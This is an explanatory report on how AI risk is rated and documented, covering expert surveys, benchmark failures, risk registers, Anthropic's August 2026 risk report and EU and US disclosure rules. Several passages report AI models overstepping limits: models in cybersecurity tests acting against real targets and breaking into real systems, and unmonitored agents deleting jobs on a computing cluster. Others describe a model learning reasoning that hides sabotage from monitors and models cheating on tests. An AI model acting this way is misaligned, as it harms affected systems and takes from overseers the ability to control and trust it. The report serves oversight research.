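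### What 272 experts said about severity

A larger panel makes the average rating more stable but doesn't remove disagreement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 areas of AI risk, such as cyberattacks, discrimination and false information. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

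For each area they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An expert might put 20 points on "minor", 50 on "substantial", 20 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". This is more informative than a single grade because it shows how unsure each expert was.

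On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards.

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The 95% interval for the 21.5% figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, does not show the extent of this disagreement because it describes the panel's average rather than the range of individual answers. If half the experts had said 1% and the other half 42%, the average would also have been 21.5%.

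Between 34 and 163 experts rated each area. With that many answers, the published interval around the average implies that the standard deviation of the answers was roughly 14 to 31 percentage points. An assessor who used 21.5% as an input would therefore hide a large disagreement among the experts.

The ranking is also uncertain. The five areas with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close for their order to mean much. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

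It is too early to say whether the experts were right. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that worried experts may be more likely to join such a panel. The averages can be tested. If they are right, the expected number of these 18 areas that have a catastrophe by late 2030 is about two or more, although one event could count in several areas. Because the experts rated areas of risk rather than models, even correct forecasts wouldn't show which models are dangerous.

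### Faults in the benchmarks behind the ratings

Assessors can also agree because they all rely on the same bad evidence. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 benchmarks for language models and lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, along with 196 measures against these failures. Its scoring method, BenchRisk, rates a benchmark from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions, depending on how much of the known risk the benchmark's makers have reduced.

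Developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust their model until it scores well. McGregor and colleagues gave this failure a severity of 0.8 and assumed at first that it was certain to happen. If the benchmark's makers restrict access, the likelihood falls by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gains 0.56 points before rescaling.

The weakest dimension was longevity, or how well a benchmark stays informative over time. Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less. Academic researchers usually publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, which makes contamination more likely. Sixteen benchmarks also defined their task too broadly for their questions to cover it properly.

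These faults could affect the loan tool. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, scored 0 for longevity. If the language model had seen the BBQ questions in training, its score could be misleadingly good, and reviewers might all agree that the model was fair because they had relied on the same score. The lender would learn more by testing the model on a private set of its own applications.

BenchRisk depends on judgement too. Five reviewers separately checked which of the 196 measures BBQ had in place. They all agreed on 117, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, which indicates only moderate agreement. The top-scoring benchmark, AILuminate, shares an author with BenchRisk, and McGregor and colleagues plan to accept benchmark makers' own statements without requiring proof. BenchRisk's total scores are therefore less useful than its list of failures, which an assessor can check against any benchmark.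 A low score means that a benchmark's makers have done little to prevent known problems, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark's results are wrong.

### Whether high ratings predict harm

There appears to be no published study that tests whether AI models with higher risk ratings later cause more harm. That is a serious gap because people use these ratings to decide which models need more safeguards.

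The closest evidence comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to investors in US securities filings. The researchers could match 1,901 incidents to filings from before and after the event. In 55% of cases, the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and in 50% it didn't do so in its next filing either.

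Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. Companies must tell investors about risks that matter financially, so they have little reason to list harms that fall on other people. The US banking definition of model risk has a similar gap. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared model cards, in which developers describe their models, with real incidents and found that the cards cover fraud and manipulation too little.

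Neither comparison tests ratings. A company could cover every future incident by listing every possible risk, but its list wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix. This has happened with cybersecurity. Earlier research found that companies that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to have breaches later. The link weakened after US regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies then disclosed these risks even if they weren't especially exposed. Ratings would have the same problem if they put too many risks in the top tier.

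Past incidents alone can't show whether a rating was accurate, because a high rating can lead a developer to restrict the model. For example, if nobody uses Astra for a serious attack, OpenAI's Critical rating may have been too high, or its restrictions may have worked. Popular models also have more incidents simply because more people use them.

### A test that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test the ratings directly by having independent teams score the same models and then waiting to see what happens. A regulator or an insurer would be well placed to organise this, because it could get records from many companies. The test might run as follows:

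1. The organisers choose about 200 AI systems already in use, each with a fixed model version, a stated purpose and known safeguards.
2. At least three teams assess every system from the same evidence. They don't see each other's ratings or the developer's own.
3. Each team gives a risk tier and also a probability for a defined event, such as at least 50 confirmed wrongful refusals within a year. The organisers seal these answers.
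4. A separate group counts the events without knowing the ratings. It uses complaints, company logs and samples of old cases as well as news reports.
5. The organisers compare the ratings with the results, allowing for how many people used each system.

Logs are important because companies report fewer than 2% of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' data. People should also check the counting, because in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a language model was worse than human raters at identifying the relevant events in cases of injury by autonomous vehicles, though it did well on chatbot cases.

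Suppose the teams rate 50 systems high-risk and 150 low-risk, and 15 systems in each group have an incident. That is 30% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. If the rates were 12% and 10%, the ratings would be almost useless for choosing which systems to check. The test needs to be fairly large, because with only ten systems in each group, rates of 30% and 10% would mean three incidents and one, which could easily be luck.

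The ratings should also predict incidents better than simple measures such as the number of users or past complaints. Otherwise, a regulator could use those measures and save the cost of a full assessment. To account for safeguards, the teams should estimate residual risk, and the organisers should record any safeguards that change during the year.

This design would work for harms that happen often, such as wrongful refusals or leaks of personal data. It can't show whether ratings predict catastrophes, because there are few frontier models and there may be no catastrophes to compare the ratings with. For those models, the teams could predict earlier steps towards harm, such as whether outside testers will get past the safeguards within six months. Accurate predictions would show that the teams understand those steps, but they would still have to use judgement to estimate the probability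 of the final harm.

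## Assessing the model, the system or the whole organisation

Even an accurate rating can miss harms that come from outside what the assessors rated. If they test only the language model in the loan tool, they won't discover that busy officers accept the tool's recommendations without reading them. Even testing the whole tool won't reveal that the developer lets contractors use the same model without safety filters. People therefore disagree about whether an assessment should start from the model, the AI system or the organisation.

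### Arguments for each unit

The model is the easiest of the three to specify exactly. A developer can give it a version number and keep a copy, so a second team can repeat the first team's tests on the same version. One set of tests can also serve many users. If 500 lenders license the model, one thorough study of bias in its summaries costs far less than 500 separate studies, and most of the lenders couldn't afford a good study of their own.

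Some dangers also depend heavily on which model is running. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access and their usual safeguards off. Ten runs led to unsanctioned actions against real targets, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. All the models faced the same challenge, so the difference is probably due at least partly to the models, but comparing their rates would require knowing how many runs each had.

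The best argument for assessing systems rather than models is that one model can be part of several systems. In mid-2026 Anthropic offered the same weights under two names. Claude Fable 5 had broad filters and was open to ordinary customers, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only by invitation. An assessor who looked only at the weights would have to rate the two equally, even though a criminal would face different obstacles with each.

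The setting can also create a danger that the model's developer never intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. A configuration error in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old runs. Someone checking the environment's network settings could have found the error without knowing anything about Claude.

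Systems are harder to keep track of than models, though. The lender can change its tool's instructions the day after a test, and the results then describe a slightly different system. Results from one lender's tool may also be a poor guide to another's, so a regulator that required tests of systems would have far more of them to run.

The organisation decides which systems exist, who may use them and what happens after a bad test result. It also protects the model weights. A capability test can show what a thief would gain by stealing a model, but estimating the chance of theft requires examining the company's security. Anthropic's current protections are meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, and the company acknowledges that they don't cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers.

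Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a non-profit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of the leading developers, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. Brundage (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, written with a large group of coauthors, wants these audits to cover internal use of models, information security and the way companies make safety decisions, as well as released products. (AVERI also grades audits by how much assurance they provide.)

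The argument for assessing the whole organisation is strong for developers whose best models may never reach the public. A company could pass every test of its released product while its staff used a more capable model with weaker controls.

An assessment of an organisation can rely too much on paperwork. A company might have a risk committee and a well-written policy and still have a model that readily helps people attack hospitals. Averaging risk across models can also mislead, because if a company has one dangerous model and twenty harmless ones, a single "medium" rating for the whole company is wrong for every model.

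### What a risk register adds

Most large organisations already try to see all their risks together in a risk register. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a series of guides, IR 8286, on using registers for cybersecurity. The main guide, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), explains why organisations should combine risk measures that staff usually handle one system at a time. Another guide in the series describes how cybersecurity registers feed into an enterprise register and then an enterprise risk profile, which supports decisions about the organisation's objectives.

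The guides are about cybersecurity and not AI models in particular, but a lender could pass the results of its model assessments upwards in the same way. The two documents would still do different jobs:

| | Model-level risk assessment | Risk register |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One named model version | All the main risks to an organisation |
| Question | What harm could this model do, and may we use it? | Which risks could affect our objectives, and who is handling them? |
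| Evidence | Tests, incident records, expert estimates | Summaries of assessments, audits and incidents |
| Owner | The model's owner, with an independent reviewer | A named manager for each row |
| Scale | Whatever suits the method, such as a capability threshold or a probability | One scale for every risk, often five grades or a sum of money |
| Trigger for an update | A new version, new use or new evidence | A scheduled review, or a change in a rating or response |
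| Reader | The reviewer, the approver and later the auditor | Directors and senior managers |

Most of the other differences depend on who reads the assessment. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (2025) stresses that directors and senior leaders need a clear picture of cybersecurity risk at all times. They can't get one from several hundred model assessments that use different scales. At a bank with 600 models, listing five hazards for each would produce 3,000 rows, more than any board member would read.

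### The loan tool in one row

Suppose the lender has added the second check on refusals, which should bring the expected cost to applicants down to $60,000 a year. Its risk manager enters the tool in the register like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | AI screening leads staff to refuse loans wrongly |
| Category | Customers and compliance |
| Likelihood | 5 out of 5 (happens every year) |
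| Impact | 2 out of 5 ($50,000 to $250,000 a year) |
| Rating | Medium |
| Response | Second check on refusals |
| Owner | Head of lending |
| Status | In place; next review in March |

The impact grade stays at 2 whether the cost is below or well above the lender's $100,000 limit, so the register doesn't show whether the tool has passed its own assessment.

The row also leaves out the doubt about how carefully officers read outside the trial. It gives no model version, so it will stay unchanged if the developer replaces the model in February. Hidden text in uploaded documents would need a separate row. A director can't tell from "wrongly" whether the errors affect applicants at random or mostly affect one ethnic group. Errors concentrated on one group would be a much more serious legal and moral problem, even at the same total cost.

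The row loses detail, but the head of lending now has to answer for the risk, and the board can compare it with a leaking roof at the data centre or a shortage of trained staff when it sets next year's budget. A longer row would make that comparison harder. The lender could recover most of the important detail by adding a link to the full assessment, the model version, and a yes or no for whether the risk is within its limit.

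### Failures that several tools share

Adding up the grades in a risk register doesn't work because they are ranks, and some entries, such as a capability threshold and a loan tool's error rate, measure different kinds of things. Combining probabilities instead requires knowing how the failures are related.

Suppose the lender has three AI tools, one to screen loans, one to detect fraud and one to answer customers. Each has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three tools fail in the same year is:

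0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

That is about once in 8,000 years. But if all three tools use the same language model, and only a fault in that model can make them fail, they always fail together. The chance is then 5%, or once in 20 years, which is 400 times as high.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the shared model has a 2% chance of a fault that stops every tool, and each tool also has its own separate faults, which bring its total to 5%. The results are:

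| | Independent | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one tool fails | 14.3% | 10.7% | 5% |
| Chance that all three fail | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 5% |
| Average number of tool failures a year | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The bottom row is the same in each case, so adding up expected failures shows no difference between them. That is good enough for a budget if every failure costs the same whenever it happens. But the lender's staff may be able to cover for one broken tool for a week, and they certainly couldn't cover for three. Independent failures would also tend to come months apart, while a bad update to the shared model could stop everything on the same morning.

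Sharing a model also has advantages, because the lender has fewer bad years overall and one repair fixes all three tools. If the lender moved one tool to another developer's model, and the two models failed independently, the chance of losing all three tools would fall from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance of losing at least one would rise from 5% to 9.75%. The move seems worthwhile if the lender could survive losing some of the tools but not all three, though the two models might still rely on the same cloud provider and so fail together.

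In 2011, US bank supervisors told banks to consider model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, noting that shared data, assumptions and methods could affect several models at once. Tools built on the same base model are an extreme case, since they share nearly everything except their instructions. The current guidance excludes generative AI, so banks have to apply this approach to such tools on their own initiative.

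The same reasoning applies to materiality. Each of the three tools might be minor enough for a light review, but losing all three could close the lender for a week. The lender should therefore record the base model and version behind every tool, and give the shared model its own row in the register, with an owner responsible for the manual fallback.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's second company-wide risk report, published on August 14, 2026, shows some of what a developer can find when it looks beyond the model. The 186-page report covers the period up to July 15 and includes two models that Anthropic had not released, which it calls Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely.

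Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and that its staff use both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. On a set of past internal research problems, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would suggest that a model could fully replace its research staff.

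Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so an assessment triggered by a planned release would never cover it. A developer can still assess internal models individually, and Anthropic did review Model 2 before using it widely, with use starting in places with better controls. But that review was much shorter than the one before a public release, and outsiders can't request an assessment of a model they don't know exists.

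The most serious disclosure concerned the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without any screening that could stop someone seeking such weapons.

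The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so Anthropic had no record to alert a reviewer. Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

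That is reassuring if Sonnet 5 flagged the conversations that mattered. But Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, because the February report had not considered the contractors' platforms.

To find this gap, an assessor would have needed to list every route to the model and check the settings on each one. No test of Claude itself would have revealed it, because the model had the same abilities on every platform, and a test of the filters on the public service would have found them running.

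Three other problems from the report, as The Next Web and thezvi describe them, also needed someone to look at the company's own operations:

| Problem | What brought it to light | Where an assessor could have looked |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without biology filters | A tip from outside | The security of the vendors' platform |
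| An employee's AI agents, which nobody was monitoring, deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster | The deletion itself | The staff and clusters that monitoring left out |
| Grading during training took account of the model's written reasoning in 5.1% of Mythos Preview's episodes | Later analysis of training runs | Training records |

The last problem arises when a model's reasoning affects its reward. The model may then learn to write reasoning that looks good, and monitors that read it will catch less. Anthropic believes this happened to some extent with Mythos Preview, and the damage showed in a test of whether monitors could catch the model's hidden sabotage. Testing the model could therefore reveal the problem, but finding the cause required the training records.

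A company-wide report can still have large gaps, because it may omit harms that the company hasn't listed. Anthropic's report has no chapter on offensive hacking, because hacking isn't one of the four threats that the company's policy covers. Yet incidents in cybersecurity tests were the main reason that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned behaviour from very low to low, as ai.rud.is points out.

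Readers also have to trust that Anthropic disclosed its worst findings. GovAI values the reports for their transparency but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. In April Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review, but the trust did not use that power for the August report.

### Why EU law starts from the model

The EU nevertheless attaches its duties on systemic risk to models. Legislators explained in the AI Act's recitals that they wanted to define general-purpose models clearly and separately from AI systems for legal certainty. They also reasoned that companies building products on a model need to understand its abilities, and usually only the developer can provide that information.

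Models are also a convenient basis for legal duties. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can check that figure, whereas a rule for companies with "poor safety practices" would lead to long legal disputes. The rule applies equally to a famous developer and to a small firm that builds one very capable model.

Shared failures are another argument for the EU's choice. Suppose 500 lenders use a model that writes worse summaries for one ethnic group. If one lender wrongly refuses an applicant, the next is more likely to refuse them too, and no lender can see this in its own register. Only the developer can fix the problem for everyone.

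Duties that start with a model can also extend to the organisation. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code must protect their models' weights, assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company, and describe their safeguards in the Model Report. The disagreement with AVERI is therefore mostly about whether someone independent should check the company's operations even where no particular model prompts it. The contractor platforms are a good reason for such a check, because a developer could have described its filters in good faith without knowing that they were off for 50,000 people.

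Lawmakers could also combine the two triggers. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for a law on advanced AI would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and would use revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. This would spare small firms much work, but it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model. That seems a poor trade-off if the harm could be catastrophic.

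### Evidence that would settle the dispute

For common harms, researchers could compare organisations that use the same model. Suppose 30 lenders screen loans with one version, and an independent team rechecks a random sample of each lender's refusals. If wrongful refusals range from 1 to 40 per 10,000 applications after the team allows for differences between applicants, the model can't explain the variation, and assessors should spend more time on the lenders. If the rates are all close to 10 and rise to 20 when the developer releases an update, assessors should test the model first.

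Frontier developers are too few for this kind of comparison, and the harms are too rare. A better test would be to plant faults and see who finds them. With a developer's consent, organisers could hide 30 harmless faults of different kinds:

- a model version with a concealed ability, to stand in for a dangerous one
- a product whose filter fails on long documents
- an internal platform where nobody has turned the filter on

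Three teams would then search with the same budget. One would get only the model, another the products built on it, and the third access to staff, settings and records. If the third team found nearly all 30, including the concealed ability, AVERI's view would look very strong. If it missed most of the faults in the model, a law that relied on examining organisations would leave a serious gap.

The organisers would have to choose the mix of faults carefully, because a test with 25 misconfigured platforms would favour the team with access to the settings. They could base the mix on real incidents and near misses from several developers. Anthropic's disclosures alone would be a biased sample, since many of them came from the company's searches of its own operations, and few other developers have published a comparable list.

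## What is written down for auditors

An auditor may arrive a year after an assessment ends, when some of the assessors have changed jobs and the developer has replaced the model. The auditor then depends heavily on what the assessors wrote down, whether they rated a model, a system or a whole company. People disagree about how much assessors should record and who should be allowed to read it, because full records take time to keep and can reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

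### The trail behind one rating

Suppose the lender gives its loan tool a 3 out of 5 for the likelihood of wrongly recommending a refusal. To check that 3, an auditor needs a trail like this:

| Item | The lender's record |
|---|---|
| Scale | 3 means that 0.1% to 1% of applications get a wrongful recommendation to refuse; 4 means more than 1% and up to 10% |
| Version | Licensed model 4.2, with version 17 of the lender's instructions |
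| Test settings | 20,000 past applications chosen at random, one run each, standard settings |
| Raw results | 100 wrongful recommendations (0.5%), with a saved copy of every output |
| Person responsible | A named model risk analyst |
| Date | September 14, 2026 |
| Approval | Head of model risk, September 21, for six months |
| Exception | The approver let the analyst leave out 600 handwritten applications, although the lender's policy requires testing them |
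| Later changes | November 3: the developer installs an urgent security update. November 5: a retest finds 30 wrongful recommendations in 2,000 applications (1.5%). The rating rises to 4 and the head of model risk suspends the approval |

The auditor can redo the division and confirm that an error rate of 0.5% gives a rating of 3. The exception for the 600 handwritten applications is more doubtful. If the tool would have got more than 106 of them wrong (about 18%), the error rate across all 20,600 applications would have been above 1%, and the rating should have been 4 from the start. Nobody tested the tool on the handwritten applications, but because the lender recorded the exception, the auditor knows to ask for that test.

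The update matters even more because, at an error rate of 1.5%, with staff missing 15% of the errors and an average loss of $2,000, wrongful refusals would cost applicants $180,000 a year. An auditor who saw only the September entries would not know that this figure exceeds the lender's limit of $100,000.

The saved outputs are worth keeping even if the lender expects to rerun the test, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions and a developer may withdraw an old version. Under the European Commission's safety chapter, evaluations should be reproducible, meaning other people can get consistent results with the same inputs, code and conditions. Developers can show this by having outsiders repeat the work, or by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough of their test data and code. The lender can't preserve a model it only licenses, but an auditor can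 at least use the saved outputs to check whether the analyst marked them correctly.

Keeping everything also means storing a second copy of details from thousands of people's bank statements, which could be stolen. The lender could instead keep only case numbers and outputs in the test file, leave the original documents in its lending records, and let the auditor open a random sample of them.

### The main documents and their readers

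No single document in common use contains the whole trail for every reader:

| Document | Main contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's model inventory | Every model in use or development, and its main risks | Managers, internal auditors, supervisors |
| Bank's validation file | Tests, known limits, reviewers' recommendations and the responses | The same |
| Model card or system card | Purpose, training, test results, safeguards | The public |
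| EU Model Documentation Form | Technical properties, training, energy use, intended use | Firms building on the model; authorities on request |
| EU technical file (Annex IV) | Design, data, tests, human oversight and risk management of a high-risk system | Regulators and outside assessors |
| EU Model Report | Evidence and reasons for accepting systemic risks | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
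| California and New York release reports | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The public |
| California and New York internal-use summaries | Risks from models that the developer's own staff use | State officials, in confidence |

The OCC and two other US bank regulators want banks to keep an inventory with enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together, and documentation that tracks recommendations, responses, exceptions and changes. A bank can reasonably document its less material models in less detail, but leaving a model out of the inventory is worse, because an auditor who doesn't know that a model exists can't ask about it.

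Neither model cards nor system cards have a fixed format, but a system card usually has more detail about the safeguards around the model and the tests done before release.

Developers who follow the transparency part of the EU code fill in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. They must offer firms that build on the model the parts of the form meant for such firms, but authorities have to request the parts meant for authorities. Developers complete the form for each model version, according to *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The lender could use the form to check which version it licensed, but not to find out how often that version misreads payslips.

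Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the technical file for a high-risk system must contain. A lender in the EU that built its own tool for screening personal loans would have to prepare this file before using the tool, keep it up to date, and store it for ten years. The file covers the system's purpose, design, data, accuracy, human oversight, risk management and changes over its life. It must also include test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. An auditor could retrace a good part of the lender's rating from such a file.

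That duty doesn't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, in effect from July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems such as the loan tool and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish the technical standards, but until then auditors will often have to rely on whatever the lender chose to record.

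### What the Model Report must contain

The Model Report requires more evidence than the other documents developers write. In it, a developer that signs the European Commission's safety chapter must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. The developer must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. It must describe each version of the model on the market and how it intends the model to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything).

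The supporting evidence includes:

- all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the methods testers used to bring out the model's abilities
- at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products
- the safeguards and their limits, and the kinds of attacker that the security measures should stop
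- available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

The five random examples let the AI Office see what the model did instead of relying on a score, but so few can easily miss bad behavior. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs on a test, five random runs would include no cheating 59% of the time. With 50 runs, that would happen only about 0.5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and probably should for any test that is central to the developer's argument.

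The deadlines depend on what has happened:

| Situation | When the report is due |
|---|---|
| The developer places a new model on the EU market | By the same time |
| The developer needs longer | Up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith and already has an interim report |
| Something seriously undermines the case for accepting the risk | An update within a reasonable time |
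| The model remains among the developer's most capable on the market | An update at least every six months |
| The developer has approved an update | To the AI Office within five business days |

A near miss or a change in the model, its use or the evidence can require an update. The developer must finish the update before making a deliberate change to the model. The developer can skip a six-monthly update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed, so an auditor can find out what the developer believed at each point.

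The extra 15 business days weaken the report as a check on release. The interim report has to contain the developer's reasons for proceeding, but not the full test results. Customers could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence for those reasons.

Developers must also keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. They have to keep track of their key decisions, but needn't store those records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves work, though a developer could be tempted to make its past reasoning look better while compiling the records. An auditor should ask for the original messages and minutes, with their dates.

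Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documentation, including such records, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027, for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

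### Release reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. Its full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations.

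These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework. They can put these summaries in a system card. Neither law requires them to publish raw results, test settings or the name of the person who accepted the risk, so a reader may see the conclusion but be unable to retrace how the developer reached it.

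The two laws are close copies with some important differences:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Description of safety practices | How the developer approaches each topic | "In detail" |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to |
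| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

California is still deciding how much detail it wants in the frameworks companies write under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists this among the state's early choices about how to carry out the law. The report describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the means to verify their claims. Verification will be difficult if a framework is so vague that almost any conduct complies with it.

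A recent dispute shows why it matters that one document can be checked against another. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to assigning new models risk tiers for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

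OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The cards report results under the company's older Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have done the assessments without publishing the results, so the missing tiers don't prove that it skipped them. An auditor could settle this by asking for the dated internal record of each tier assignment.

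### What public documentation leaves out

The gap in OpenAI's cards is unusual in being easy to state, because the company had promised a specific result. To measure gaps more generally, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the public documentation of 50 models. They describe their framework as having 23 items in eight sections, although their scoring table has 36 lines:

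| Section | Weight | Examples of items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | Deception, hallucinations, attempts to bypass safeguards, bias |
| Critical risk | 20% | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety, privacy |
| Model details | 15% | Version, release date, architecture |
| Model data | 15% | Training data and how the developer processed it |
| Intended use | 10% | Uses, users, uses to avoid |
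| Inputs and outputs | 6% | Formats and length limits |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Hardware, software, energy |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | Safeguards |

An automated system searched the web for information on each item. Three language models then rated the information as detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority rating was used. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

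Disclosure was weakest on deception, where the 50 models lost a total of 148 points. They lost 124 points on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and 116 on child safety. Each of these items is worth 4 points per model, or 200 in all, so the models lost 74%, 62% and 58% of the available points. The order partly reflects the weights, though. Red-teaming results are worth only 1 point per model, so the models could lose at most 50 points on them.

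Like SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, these scores cover only what developers wrote down, so a badly designed deception test could get full marks if the developer described it in detail. Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking the language models' judgements against human ones, and a document the search missed would count as absent. None of the 36 lines covers who accepted the risk or what exceptions they made, so an auditor might be unable to retrace a rating even if the developer had a perfect score.

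The information can be hard to find even when developers publish it. In a separate sample of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. They propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that all important models would report in a machine-readable format. That would make it much easier to notice when a developer drops a safety result from one version to the next.

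### Biological tests that are hard to compare

Common headings wouldn't help much if developers put incompatible results under them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that providers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

For example, suppose novices complete 30% of a set of laboratory tasks with either of two models. One developer compares them with people who have a search engine and complete 20%, so it reports that its model makes novices 1.5 times as successful. The other compares them with people who have only textbooks and complete 10%, so it reports that its model makes novices three times as successful. The second model looks twice as dangerous, although novices did equally well with both.

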